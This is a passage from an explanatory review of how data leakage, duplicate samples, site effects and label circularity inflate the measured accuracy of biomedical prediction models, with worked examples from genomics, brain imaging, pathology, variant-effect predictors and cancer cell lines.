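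A high nuisance score shows that the real predictor could use the artefact, not that it does. Some nuisance variables are also linked to disease for ordinary reasons. A specialist hospital sees sicker patients, for example, so the site would predict the diagnosis even if every laboratory worked identically. Subtracting the nuisance score from the predictor's score does not isolate the biological signal, because the biological and nuisance information may overlap. A better next step is to test the predictor within a single batch, as Sepich-Poore and colleagues did with sequencing centres.

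A low nuisance score is reassuring only about the recorded variables the team included, such as run dates and machine names. Empty readings can also pick up differences that nobody recorded, such as how long the serum stood before freezing. In pathology, the equivalent is the blank margin of a slide, since hospitals can leave recognisable signatures in their images.

Teams can prevent most of the problem by assigning samples to runs at random, so that each run contains a similar mix of patients and controls. The Institute of Medicine also recommends revalidating the results after every change of procedure. It says that an external test set, processed separately, would have greatly reduced the ovarian team's risk. If diagnosis and run date are completely confounded, no statistical correction can help, and the laboratory has to run new samples.

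## Experiments that plant errors on purpose and measure the effect

The reanalysts of the Duke, ovarian and microbiome studies had to work out afterwards how much each fault had added to a score. Researchers can also measure this directly by building the same predictor twice from the same data, once correctly and once with a deliberate error, and comparing the scores.

### Choosing genes before cross-validation

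Around 2001, several teams reported that two or three genes could classify tissue samples with almost no mistakes. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, reanalysed two of the public datasets behind these reports. One has readings for 2,000 genes in 62 colon samples, 40 from tumours and 22 from normal tissue. The other has readings for 7,129 genes in 72 leukaemias of two types.

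The usual practice was to choose the genes by comparing all the samples and then cross-validate. Ambroise and McLachlan instead chose the genes again in every round, using only that round's training samples. With a standard formula for combining genes, the usual practice gave an error rate of 6.5% on the colon data, using three genes. The corrected estimate was about 15%, even with more genes. On the leukaemia data, the estimate rose from zero to about 5%.

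The researchers checked the correction by splitting the colon samples into two halves of 31, choosing genes in one half and testing them in the other. Over 50 such splits, the average error never fell below 17.5%, and the corrected cross-validation gave an error close to this.

A separate test set does not prevent bias if its samples were used to choose the genes. One of the earlier teams repeatedly split its samples into training and test sets, but only after using all the samples to choose three genes. The team's test error was 10.7% for the colon data and zero for the leukaemia data, still well below the corrected estimates.

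Ambroise and McLachlan then shuffled the labels of the colon samples 20 times, so that any link between a gene and a label was due to chance. When they chose the genes before cross-validation, the cross-validated error was close to zero with 128 genes and about 10% with eight. When they chose the genes within each round, the error was 40% to 45%, roughly what guessing gives with 40 samples of one kind and 22 of the other.

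Noise can score this well because there are many genes to choose from. Suppose a study has 30 responders, 30 non-responders and 2,000 genes unrelated to response, and a researcher keeps the 20 genes that best separate the groups. If the readings are independent and follow a bell curve, each of these genes alone classifies about 65% of the patients correctly by chance. The average of the 20 classifies about 95% correctly, because each gene is wrong about different patients. Cross-validation after this step cannot detect the problem, because the researcher has already used every held-out patient to choose the genes. On new patients, the average would be right about half the time.

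### Five planted leaks in brain imaging

Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, planted five kinds of leakage in four datasets of brain scans. The smallest dataset had about 400 to 600 children and young people, and the largest nearly 8,000 children. Each participant lay at rest in a scanner that recorded brain activity. Software then calculated how closely activity in each pair of 268 brain regions rose and fell together, which gives 35,778 numbers per person.

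The models predicted age, a score on a reasoning test and a score for attention problems. Rosenblatt and colleagues measured success by *r*, the correlation between predicted and actual values, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. These are the results for the smallest dataset:

| | Attention problems | Reasoning | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r* without leakage | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
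| **Change in *r* after planting a leak** | | | |
| Choosing brain connections from all participants | +0.47 | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| Duplicating 20% of participants | +0.28 | +0.14 | +0.04 |
| Putting relatives in both training and test sets | +0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Correcting for scanner site on all data at once | between −0.01 and 0 | between −0.01 and 0 | between −0.01 and 0 |
| Removing the effect of other characteristics on all data at once | −0.06 | −0.09 | −0.02 |

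Choosing the connections using data from all participants, including those in the test set, turned a useless predictor of attention problems into one with an *r* of 0.48. The same mistake hardly changed the prediction of age, where the real signal was already strong. Duplicating participants also inflated accuracy more for attention problems than for age, as the formula for duplicates would suggest.

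Splitting relatives between the training and test sets had little effect, but 471 of the 605 participants had no family member in the dataset. Rosenblatt and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on 563 pairs of twins from the largest dataset. Splitting the twins in the same way raised *r* by 0.04 for age and 0.02 for the other two scores.

Researchers often estimate how a characteristic such as sex affects the readings and subtract the effect. The leak that lowered the scores was to estimate this effect from the training and test data together, which reduced *r* for all three predictions in this dataset. A plausible reason is that the subtraction forces the remaining differences to cancel out over the whole dataset, so a chance excess in the training set means a deficit in the test set.

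Choosing connections from all participants had the least effect in the largest dataset, because with thousands of people the list is much the same whether or not it includes the test set. Rosenblatt and colleagues also drew small samples from each dataset. Putting relatives in both the training and test sets changed *r* for reasoning by −0.34 to +0.25 with 100 children and by −0.12 to +0.13 with 400. Most of that spread is chance, and it narrowed when they took the median of ten different splits. Choosing the connections from all participants still added 0.17 to 0.67 after they took the same median, even with 400 children.

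These results come from well-standardised scans of young people and fairly simple models. Rosenblatt and colleagues expect neural networks to be more vulnerable because they can memorise their data. They also warn that site correction would probably matter a lot if one site had scanned all the patients and another all the controls.

### Closing the leaks in a published pipeline

In *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs*, Ubaida, Haider and colleagues (2026) removed leaks in stages instead of planting them. They started with a pipeline for detecting autism that reported a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.999. The brain scans came from 871 people at 17 sites.

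1. Removing two questionnaire datasets cut the score to 0.637. Their "diagnosis" was a rule applied to the answers, such as a total of at least four out of ten, so the model only had to add up.
2. The pipeline had kept whichever version of the model did best on the test site, and had generated some of its "predictions" from the diagnoses themselves. Fixing both brought the score to 0.557.
3. The formula that combined several models had used the same people for fitting and scoring. Ubaida and colleagues refitted it on other sites and also switched to a better combination of models, which raised the score to 0.646.
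4. Estimating the site correction without the test site left 0.632.

The size of each step depends partly on their order, and the third step includes both a repair and a change of model. In a separate comparison that isolated the effect, fitting and scoring the combination on the same people raised the AUC from 0.682 to 0.697.

The site correction was again a minor leak, though large enough to affect a comparison between models. Letting the test site's own scans contribute to the correction raised the AUC of two of the five imaging models by 0.02 to 0.03, which Ubaida and colleagues say is more than the difference this field usually reports between competing designs. They audited only one pipeline for one disorder, so the size of these effects may not carry over to others.

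They also found that a neural network was 30 percentage points more accurate on its own training participants than on new people. By the formula for duplicates, that network's measured accuracy would be about six points too high if a fifth of the test set were copies of training participants.

### Image tiles from one patient on both sides

A digital slide of a tissue sample is too large for most neural networks, so researchers cut it into small square tiles. One patient can supply hundreds of tiles, so splitting them at random puts nearly every patient in both the training and test sets.

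Bussola, Maggio and colleagues (2019), in *AI slipping on tiles*, compared this with a split that kept all of a patient's tiles together. They put about 80% of the tiles in the training set each time. The table gives the test accuracy of one of their networks per tile:

| Task | Patients | Tiles split at random | Patients kept apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the organ (11 healthy tissues) | 83 | 99.9% | 99.8% |
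| Detect heart failure | 209 | 97.8% | 91.5% |
| Tell benign from malignant breast tumours | 82 | 99.4% | 92.4% |
| Name the type of breast tumour (8 types) | 82 | 94.0% | 64.4% |

The organs are so easy to tell apart that the leak did not raise accuracy. For the eight tumour types, there were only 82 patients, about ten per type, so a model could get the type right by recognising the patient. Even when each patient was scored by the share of their tiles classified correctly, accuracy on the eight types was 95.0% with a random split, against 75.2% with patients kept apart.

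A fifth of 82 patients is only about 16, so the exact gaps for breast tumours are uncertain. A high score also does not prove leakage. Bussola and colleagues raised their leakage-free result for benign and malignant tumours from 92.4% to 98.0% by first training the network on the healthy tissues.

### Slides from one hospital on both sides

Even when no patient appears in both the training and test sets, the sets can share slides from the same hospital, which resemble one another because hospitals cut, stain and scan slides differently. In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) studied TCGA slides of six cancers, contributed by many hospitals. A network could recognise the hospital with an AUC between 0.964 and 0.998. Software that evens out the colours lowered the AUC, but the average stayed above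 0.85 for every cancer.

In one experiment, researchers used slides from a single hospital, the University of Pittsburgh. They picked 23 of 69 patients at random, added an artificial staining defect to those 23 slides, and trained a network to tell them from the rest. The network separated them perfectly. Even after the colour correction that hid the defect best, the AUC was 0.934.

If a model can tell which hospital a tissue sample came from, this inflates its measured accuracy when the outcome also varies between hospitals. The University of Chicago was the only hospital where most of the breast cancer patients had African ancestry, so a model could learn to recognise that hospital's staining and appear to detect ancestry in the tissue.

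Howard and colleagues trained models to predict 58 characteristics of patients and tumours. They cross-validated each model twice, first dividing patients regardless of hospital, then keeping each hospital's patients in the same group. The AUC was lower the second time, by 0.069 on average and by as much as 0.291. Of the 56 characteristics that the models could predict the first time, 20 were no longer detectable.

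Accuracy dropped mainly for characteristics with no obvious visible basis. For ancestry in breast cancer, the AUC fell from 0.798 to 0.507. Accuracy changed little for the grade of kidney and of head and neck tumours, which pathologists judge by eye, or for most of the gene mutations the team checked.

Part of the drop may be biological, because this test also removes any link between tissue and outcome that exists at only one hospital. Some mutations were rare, which makes their scores unstable. The average drop of 0.069 is therefore a fair estimate of how much the measured accuracy overstates performance at a new hospital, but not of the effect of staining alone.

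Keeping all of a hospital's patients in the same group can also leave one group with nearly all the patients who have a rare characteristic. Howard and colleagues used an optimisation program to assign hospitals to groups with similar mixes of patients. The groups were perfectly balanced for 32 of the 58 characteristics and seriously imbalanced for seven.

The right split depends on the claim. A split by patient tests whether a model will work on a hospital's own future patients, provided the hospital's procedures stay the same. Testing whether the model works elsewhere requires a split by site or, better, an external validation.

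The problem persists in newer models. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) examined systems that answer questions about pathology slides. A simple classifier could identify the hospital from the output of two recent networks that convert slides into numbers for such systems, with AUCs of 0.955 and 0.980. One widely used test set shared no patients with its training set, but every hospital in it also appeared in training. In another, 83% of the test patients were in the training set.

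Zhang and colleagues also ran a published model on a test set that mixed patients from its training data with new ones. In all four subsets they compared, its accuracy was 3 to 8 percentage points higher on the patients from the training data. They describe the subsets as independent, but one contains another. Even the largest subset had only 58 cases from new patients. The model was right on 62.1% of those and on 65.9% of the 325 cases from training patients, and the 95% confidence interval for that gap is roughly −10 to +17 points. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is still unknown.

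### Copies that changed nothing

This kind of comparison can mislead even with a large sample, because the patients who appear twice were not chosen at random. Two 2026 studies of near-identical medical photographs show this problem.

*Towards reliable use of artificial intelligence to classify otitis media* examined pictures of the eardrum. In a dataset from Chile, 84 of the 160 test images had a near-copy in the training set, and four networks scored significantly better on those 84 than on the rest. The gap in AUC between the two groups widened from 0.08 to 0.26 as the researchers obscured more of each picture, which suggests that the networks recognised copies from incidental details.

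In *From benchmark to user*, which tested a program for oral health screening, 259 of the 1,500 test images had a near-copy in the training data. The program's detection score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.771 with those images and 0.772 without them. On those images alone it was 0.660. They contained more findings than average, so they may have been harder, which could have hidden any gain from having near-copies in training.

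### Patients who look alike

Two different patients can have such similar profiles that one is almost a copy of the other. Wang, Wong and Goh, in *How doppelgänger effects in biomedical data confound machine learning*, call such pairs data doppelgängers and argue that they make models score well however badly they were trained. *Exploiting the similarity of dissimilarities for biomedical applications and enhanced machine learning* describes their test. They trained models on randomly chosen measurements while increasing the number of look-alike pairs that had one member in the training set and the other in the test set. Accuracy should have stayed near 50%, but Zhou, Ng and colleagues (2025) report in *Detecting and mitigating doppelgänger bias in microbiome data* that it rose to nearly 100% in the earlier experiments.

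Zhou and colleagues applied the idea to gut bacteria. They counted two patients as look-alikes if they had the same diagnosis and their bacteria were more similar to each other than any patient's were to any healthy control's. About 1% to 10% of samples qualified in most of the datasets. The model classified each new sample by a vote of the five most similar training samples. As the researchers split more look-alike pairs between the training and test sets, the model's accuracy rose from about 30% to 50% for colorectal cancer, from 40% to 70% for infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, and from 85% to 95% for inflammatory bowel disease. Accuracy also rose for two other types of model.

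These figures probably overstate the harm. Look-alikes share a diagnosis by definition, so a model that relies on similar samples will tend to classify them correctly. The starting scores of 30% and 40% are also worse than guessing, which suggests that moving all the look-alikes into the training set left an unusually difficult test set.

A new patient will never be a true duplicate of a former one but may resemble one, and a model can legitimately use that resemblance. Look-alikes distort a score only if they are more common in the test than they will be in practice, for example because both samples came from one hospital on one day. Zhou and colleagues accept that removing look-alikes may discard real biological signal. Counting them and reporting the score with and without them would avoid that loss.

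### What shuffled labels can detect

A label-permutation test repeats the analysis after randomly reassigning the labels. A sound procedure should then score no better than guessing, so a higher score reveals a leak. Ambroise and McLachlan used this test to show the bias caused by choosing genes before setting the test samples aside. The test works only if the researcher shuffles the labels before choosing the genes and then repeats every step. Shuffling them afterwards gives a score near chance even when there is a leak, which makes the real score look convincing.

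The test can miss duplicates because shuffling usually gives the two copies of a specimen separate random labels, so memorising one copy does not help the model classify the other. In the earlier example, a model with a true accuracy of 0.60 scores 0.68 because 20% of the test samples are copies it has memorised. If half the samples are positive, ordinary shuffling gives a score of 0.50, and the result of 0.68 appears sound. If the researcher shuffles by specimen, so that both copies receive the same random label, the model scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60 on random labels, above the 0.50 expected without a leak.

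Bussola and colleagues shuffled labels by patient, giving all of a patient's tiles the same random label. For benign and malignant breast tumours, the correlation between predicted and recorded classes, where 0 means guessing, was 0.354 when they split the tiles at random and −0.065 when they kept each patient's tiles on one side of the split. They could shuffle this way because they knew which tiles belonged to which patient. A researcher who does not know that two samples are copies cannot shuffle them together, so the test fails where it is needed most. It also misses hospital and batch effects, as in the dispute over cancer microbes.

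### Wrong labels in benchmark test sets

The main experiment on this question is a 2021 study by Northcutt and colleagues, which covered general machine learning rather than medicine. They searched ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound for wrong labels, using software to flag suspicious examples and people to check them. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. In ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, at least 6% were wrong.

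The researchers then corrected the labels, varied the share of test examples that had originally been mislabelled, and ranked the models again. On ImageNet, the small network ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 once that share had increased by 6%. A larger network can reproduce the systematic mistakes in its training labels more faithfully, which raises its score on the uncorrected test set. Wrong labels can therefore change which model looks best, although in this example the benchmark had to be noisier than it really is.

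Medical datasets are often too small for this kind of re-ranking. In the colon data, other researchers had doubted the labels of six of the 62 samples. An error rate of 15% is about nine samples, so the doubtful labels could account for most of the mistakes. When Ambroise and McLachlan deleted the six, the bias from choosing genes early almost vanished. They cautioned that deleting every sample that is hard to classify would bring the error close to zero whichever genes they used. Only re-examining the tissue could show whether the labels were wrong or the samples were just hard to classify.

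### Which errors are large

The largest effects came from errors that gave the model the answers for particular test cases. They included using the test labels to choose measurements, putting the same patient in both the training and test sets, and using a "diagnosis" that the model could calculate from its own inputs. Any of these can make a predictor with little or no real ability look useful. Having patients from the same hospital in both sets usually inflated accuracy less, but enough to account for all of a weak result.

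Correcting for site on the training and test data together, or putting relatives in both sets, gave the model only general information about the test set and rarely changed the score by more than a few hundredths. Adjusting for other characteristics on all the data mostly lowered the score. The experiments give no single figure for the effect of wrong test labels.

The same mistake can have a large effect in one study and a negligible effect in another. It matters most when the real signal is weak and there are few patients and many measurements, as in most of the genomic predictors that reached clinical trials too early. A leak may have no visible effect in a study of 8,000 people that predicts something easy, but that is little evidence of what the same leak would do in a study of 60.

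## Predictors of harmful gene variants and the labels they are tested on

Leaks like those researchers plant on purpose also happen by accident when many teams train and test their models on the same few public databases. This is well documented for software that predicts whether rare gene variants are harmful.

Laboratories that read a patient's genes often find variants, which are changes that few other people carry. Many are missense variants, in which a change to one letter of DNA replaces one of a protein's building blocks, called amino acids, with another. Some missense variants stop the protein working and cause disease, while others have no effect. Variant predictors estimate whether a variant is more likely to be harmful or harmless, mainly from how little that position in the protein has changed during evolution and from the protein's structure. Many predictors also learn from variants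 that laboratories have already classified. Meta-predictors combine the scores of other predictors.

Laboratories place each variant in one of five classes: pathogenic (harmful), likely pathogenic, uncertain significance, likely benign and benign (harmless). They treat a variant in either pathogenic class as a diagnosis and rule out a variant in either benign class as the cause, according to *Ancestry-specific performance of variant effect predictors in clinical variant classification*. Many submit their classifications to ClinVar, a public US database where entries with stronger review get more stars. The Human Gene Mutation Database (HGMD), which requires a licence, collects variants that published studies have linked to disease. Most test labels come from these two databases.

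### The same variants in training and test data

Grimm and colleagues (2015), in *The evaluation of tools used to predict the impact of missense variants*, compared ten predictors on five datasets: HumVar, ExoVar, VariBench, predictSNP and SwissVar. They found two ways that the test data depended on the training data. In variant-level circularity, the same variants are in both. In gene-level circularity, the test variants are new but come from the same genes as the training variants. Either can make a flawed predictor appear more accurate than the others.

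Variant-level circularity occurs when a predictor is tested on variants it was trained on, and the databases used for testing contain many such variants. In *Calibration of computational tools for missense variant pathogenicity classification and ClinGen recommendations*, Pejaver, Byrne and colleagues (2022) assembled ClinVar variants to assess 13 predictors. Removing every variant they could find in the predictors' training sets reduced an intermediate set of 24,941 variants to 11,970. No single predictor had trained on all the removed variants, but comparing the predictors requires variants that none of them trained on.

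*A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Performance of Prediction Algorithms* tested seven predictors on data that overlapped with their training sets and on data that did not. All seven scored notably higher on the overlapping data, and their ranking differed with and without overlap.

Testers can't always remove the overlap between training and test data. *Clinical significance of genetic variation in hypertrophic cardiomyopathy*, a comparison of predictors for an inherited heart disease, could not fully check REVEL or FATHMM for overlap because both were trained on HGMD variants that could not be disclosed under the licence. Meta-predictors are harder to check because the data used to train their component predictors can also overlap with the test data.

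### Genes whose variants nearly all have one label

Laboratories have classified few or no variants as benign in many disease genes, and other genes have only benign variants on record. Pejaver and colleagues started with 39,111 ClinVar variants and dropped the 14,170 (36%) that were in genes with no recorded pathogenic variant.

A small invented test set shows why this matters:

| | Recorded as harmful | Recorded as harmless |
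|---|---|---|
| Gene A | 18 | 2 |
| Gene B | 2 | 18 |

Suppose a predictor calls every variant in gene A harmful and every variant in gene B harmless. It classifies 36 of the 40 variants correctly, or 90%, and its AUC is also 0.90. But it cannot distinguish between variants in the same gene, which is what a doctor needs when a patient has a new variant in gene A. On a test set with two harmful and two harmless variants from each gene, it would classify 4 of 8 correctly, with an AUC of 0.5.

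One version of FATHMM weighted its scores by how many harmful and harmless variants researchers had already recorded in related proteins, and Grimm and colleagues traced much of its apparent strength to that weighting. *Enhancing missense variant pathogenicity prediction with protein language models using VariPred* later tested FATHMM on two public datasets. The correlation between its predictions and the labels was 0.327 on genes whose variants all had the same label and 0.183 on genes with both labels. The correlations for MetaLR, a meta-predictor, were 0.221 and 0.187. The two datasets contain different variants, so part of each drop may be due to a difference in difficulty.

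In a larger test, Rastogi, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Critical assessment of missense variant effect predictors on disease-relevant variant data*, collected 6,103 pathogenic and 4,353 benign variants from 2,115 genes. They gave every variant in a gene the same score, the share of that gene's previously recorded variants that were harmful. These scores reached an AUC of 0.74, about as good as the best measure of evolutionary conservation.

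They then drew a balanced set of 2,140 variants, with equal numbers of each label in every gene. Many predictors scored lower on this set, especially meta-predictors, but those that had never trained on clinical labels did not. These included AlphaMissense, which Google DeepMind built from its protein-structure software, and ESM-1b, a protein language model that learns from protein sequences which amino acids tend to occur where.

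A balanced set can overcorrect, because some genes tolerate changes less well than others. Rastogi and colleagues could not separate this biological difference from researchers' habit of studying some genes far more than others. The drop in performance on the balanced set therefore measures how much a predictor relies on which gene a variant is in, and only part of that reliance is an error.

The same effect also occurs outside genes. Lu, Lin and Brandes (2026), in *Genomic heterogeneity inflates the performance of variant pathogenicity predictions*, evaluated large AI models that score variants anywhere in the genome. Pathogenic variants are more common in some genomic contexts than in others, which inflated the models' measured performance.

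### Predictions inside the labels

A third circularity arises because the rules for classifying variants allow computer predictions as evidence. The Association for Molecular Pathology and the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics issued joint guidelines in 2015 that grade each piece of evidence as supporting, moderate, strong or very strong. One strong and two supporting pieces make a variant likely pathogenic, as *CAGI, the Critical Assessment of Genome Interpretation, establishes progress and prospects* explains. A laboratory can count computer predictions as one supporting piece, coded PP3 for harmful and BP4 for harmless, if all the predictors it consulted agreed.

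Many laboratories now add up points instead. Teaching slides from the Mayo Foundation (2026) give 1 point for supporting evidence of harm, 2 for moderate, 4 for strong and 8 for very strong, with negative points for evidence of harmlessness. A total of 0 to 5 is uncertain, 6 to 9 is likely pathogenic, and 10 or more is pathogenic. A variant with one strong and one supporting piece of evidence has 5 points, so one more supporting prediction moves it from uncertain to likely pathogenic.

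Suppose 100 variants each have 5 points from other evidence, and 80 of them are really harmful. The laboratory's predictor flags 60 of the 80 harmful variants and 5 of the 20 harmless ones, so its true accuracy is 75%. The 65 flagged variants gain a point and become likely pathogenic. The other 35 stay uncertain, so test sets leave them out.

If someone later tests the predictor on the 65 variants, it will match every label. Leaving out the other 35 raises its score from 75% to 92%, and the five wrong labels, which match its errors, raise it to 100%. An equally accurate predictor whose errors are independent would match about 71% of the same labels. The effect is smaller in real test sets because they also include variants that had plenty of other evidence.

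Pejaver and colleagues wrote new rules for ClinGen, a US-funded consortium that sets standards for interpreting variants. They had good reason to replace the old practice. With its developers' cut-off, a popular predictor called CADD flagged 65% of rare variants from the general population as damaging. The team estimated that only about 4% of these variants were harmful. They set stricter cut-offs, and found that four predictors (BayesDel, MutPred2, REVEL and VEST4) could supply strong evidence at their highest scores. A prediction can therefore now contribute 4 of the 6 points needed. The rules limit this in several ways:

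- A laboratory should choose one predictor before it sees any scores, so that it cannot pick the most convenient result.
- The predictor should not use a variant's frequency in the population, because laboratories count rarity as separate evidence.
- A prediction and the variant's location in a critical part of the protein may together count for no more than strong evidence, because predictors already take account of location.

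These limits stop a laboratory from counting the same evidence twice when it classifies a variant, but a researcher can still test a predictor on the resulting label. Pejaver and colleagues even suggest that moderate evidence from a predictor could be enough by itself to classify a variant as likely benign, in which case the label would rest only on the prediction.

Variant records often include computer predictions. In the patients studied in *Comprehensive evaluation of AlphaMissense predictions by evidence quantification*, 2,944 of 4,085 uncertain variants (72%) had computational evidence attached. AlphaMissense agreed with 80% of the study's PP3 codes (computational evidence that a variant is harmful), so it could score higher on labels that older predictors had influenced. However, much of that agreement must come from AlphaMissense and the older predictors both being right, and test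 sets exclude uncertain variants.

*Assessment of the evidence yield for the calibrated PP3/BP4 computational recommendations* found that, with each of the four recommended predictors, the median patient with a rare disease had only one variant with strong computational evidence in a known disease gene. It concluded that the rules were unlikely to move variants wrongly into the pathogenic classes. A predictor's test scores can still be inflated, even if the labels are correct, when the predictor helped decide which variants received a label.

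The next edition of the guidelines also aims to avoid double-counting, according to a talk by Laner (2026). It is still a draft, and ClinGen warns that its pilot calculator is not for clinical use. In the pilot, reported in *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification* (Biesecker, Rehm and colleagues, 2026), more than 40 specialists classified 20 variants using the same evidence. The specialists agreed unanimously on 14 when the five classes were merged into three, so some noise remains in the labels even when everyone has the same evidence.

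### Newer variants and cleaner labels

The simplest way to avoid variant-level circularity is to test only on variants added to databases after training ended. *Evaluation of in silico algorithms for use with ACMG/AMP clinical variant interpretation* did this for REVEL, which was trained on variants available until October 2015. Rastogi and colleagues used variants recorded between November 2021 and April 2023 to compare 60 predictors, none of which had been trained on later clinical labels. They also excluded new variants that changed the same amino acid as an older one.

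Two meta-predictors, ClinPred and MetaRNN, had the highest AUC, 0.92. Both use a variant's population frequency, which laboratories also use as evidence that a variant is benign. When Rastogi and colleagues matched the frequencies of pathogenic and benign variants, the performance of predictors that use frequency fell the most. ClinPred and MetaRNN still outperformed most others at separating very rare benign variants from pathogenic ones, so some of their lead is probably real.

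Testing on newer variants does not solve the problem of labels based partly on predictions, and may make it worse, because laboratories can now give predictions more weight when they classify variants. Rastogi and colleagues reduced the risk by keeping only the pathogenic and benign classes, which usually need more evidence than the "likely" ones. They also tested predictors on 47 variants with at least two stars. Nearly every predictor did better on these, and some reached a perfect AUC. The labels were either more accurate or more circular, but it is not possible to tell which from 47 variants.

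A very high score can be a sign that a predictor is reproducing errors in the test labels. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a perfect predictor scores 95%. A predictor that scores 97% disagrees with only 3% of the labels, so it must match at least two-fifths of the wrong ones.

The direct remedy is to remove predictions from the evidence used to assign the labels. *A scalable approach to resolving variants of uncertain significance* did this with ClinGen's records, which list the evidence behind each expert classification. It removed the predictive and experimental evidence, reclassified the variants, and used the new classes to test classifications based only on the removed evidence. ClinVar entries often lack the detail needed to do this. Pejaver and colleagues asked for entries to include the predictor's version and raw score, and in 2025 Rastogi and colleagues were still calling for ClinVar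 and similar databases to document their evidence.

### Testing against laboratory measurements

Experiments can provide test data without clinical labels. In deep mutational scanning, a laboratory makes thousands of versions of one gene, each with a different change, and measures how well each version works. For example, it may put them into yeast cells that need the gene's protein to grow, then measure which cells multiply.

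Livesey and Marsh (2025), in *Variant effect predictor correlation with functional assays is reflective of clinical classification*, compared 97 predictors with laboratory measurements for 207,460 variants in 36 human proteins. They left out variants found in ClinVar or in gnomAD, a database of variants from the general population. Within each protein, they checked how closely each predictor's ranking of the variants matched the ranking from the laboratory measurements. Working one protein at a time removes gene-level circularity, because knowing the gene does not help to rank its variants. They then compared the predictors two at a time, using only variants that both had scored, and ranked them by how often each did better.

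CPT-1, which combines protein language models with structural information, won 92.8% of its comparisons, and AlphaMissense won 90.7%. Livesey and Marsh then used clinical data to test how well 83 of the predictors separated ClinVar's pathogenic variants from other variants in gnomAD. This time they did not exclude variants the predictors had been trained on. SNPred rose from 13th on the laboratory data to first, and MetaRNN rose from 18th to second. No predictor built without human population and clinical data was in the top ten.

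Among predictors that had used no such data, win rates in the two tests had a correlation of 0.978. Among those trained on clinical labels, the correlation was 0.839, and most did better on the clinical test than their laboratory results would suggest. Livesey and Marsh attribute the difference almost entirely to circularity. That is likely to be the main reason, but predictors trained on clinical labels might also have learned something about disease that the experiments miss. The two VARITY predictors support the circularity explanation. They trained on clinical labels but did no better on the clinical test than their laboratory results would suggest. VARITY's published score for each variant comes from a version of the model that did not train on that variant, according to *Calibration of additional computational tools expands ClinGen recommendation options for variant classification*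 (Bergquist, Stenton and colleagues, 2025).

Laboratory measurements also have limits. The 36 proteins are a tiny fraction of the roughly 20,000 that human genes encode. The best predictor for each protein had an average correlation of only 0.58 with the measurements, and an experiment may test a function unrelated to the disease. *Why variant effect predictors and multiplexed assays agree and disagree* (2026) found that the two agreed on most clinically relevant variants and that both had weaknesses where they differed. Developers have also started to train predictors on these measurements, so Livesey and Marsh had to exclude some proteins for five predictors, including CPT-1, to avoid testing them on their own training data.

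### Population data and the choice of a predictor

A test can use variants from the general population in place of those labelled benign, as Livesey and Marsh's clinical test did. This gives many more variants and a more realistic task, because doctors mostly need to tell rare harmful variants from rare harmless ones. Some population variants are harmful but not yet classified, which slightly lowers a good predictor's score.

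Another approach is to check, without using variant labels, whether people who carry high-scoring variants have more disease or different test results. PrimateAI-3D was within a few points of AlphaMissense on the newer clinical variants but outperformed it on data from rare-disease patients and biobanks. The best predictor therefore depends partly on how predictors are evaluated, even among models that did not train on clinical labels.

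A laboratory's choice of cut-off may matter more than its choice among the leading predictors. Bergquist and colleagues applied the ClinGen method to AlphaMissense, ESM-1b and VARITY, and found at best modest improvements over the four predictors already recommended. AlphaMissense's developers call a variant likely pathogenic above a score of 0.564, but under the ClinGen method a score had to reach 0.792 to count as supporting evidence, the weakest level. Since these predictors can now contribute points towards a variant's classification, future ClinVar labels may partly depend on their predictions too.

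Cut-offs that are right on average can still be wrong for a particular gene, according to *Calibration of variant effect predictors on genome-wide data masks heterogeneous performance* (2024). Checking them one gene at a time is difficult because there are few labels. *Beyond the Black Box*, a 2026 study of *ACVRL1*, a gene linked to an inherited bleeding disorder, tested its models on the best-supported labels. A model that used REVEL and population frequency had an AUC of 0.995, and one that used neither had 0.930. The gap could come from useful information in those two inputs or from circularity, and only nine of the 117 variants were on the benign side.

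## Cell lines that appear on both sides of the test

Variant predictors can score well because the same genes are in their training and test data. Drug response predictors have a similar problem when the same cell lines are in both.

Researchers use cell lines because a patient can take only a few drugs, whereas a laboratory can keep growing a line and test hundreds on it. The Cancer Therapeutics Response Portal (CTRP), a public collection of these experiments, holds about 400,000 dose–response curves for 886 lines and 545 compounds. Cell-line data contain real biology. In the NCI-60 panel, for example, lines that make more of the enzyme that breaks down fluorouracil tend to resist that drug. Ring, Chang and colleagues (2008), in *Gene expression patterns within cell lines are predictive of chemosensitivity*, compared gene activity in 59 of the panel's lines with the effects of thousands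 of compounds and checked the results on seven other lines. They estimated that only about 5% of the gene–drug pairs with a correlation above 0.6 were false positives.

A test on cell lines is often less independent than it looks. Two lines with different names may come from the same patient, a random split may put every line in both the training and test data, or two separate screens may have used the same lines.

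### Two names for one patient

Cell lines get mixed up when somebody mislabels a flask, or when a few cells of a fast-growing line get into another dish and take it over. A study cited by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2006), in *Comparative analysis and integrative classification of NCI60 cell lines and primary tumors*, found that 15% of a set of 500 leukaemia lines were misidentified. Horbach and Halffman (2017), in *The ghosts of HeLa*, found 32,755 articles reporting research on misidentified cells.

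Laboratories check a cell line's identity with a DNA fingerprint. At certain places in the human genome, a short piece of DNA repeats several times in a row, and the number of repeats varies from person to person. Everyone inherits one copy of each place from each parent. The laboratory copies these stretches, measures their lengths and lists the number of repeats in each. The kit used in *Comprehensive molecular analysis of 26 newly established human pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma* reads 15 such places and a sex marker.

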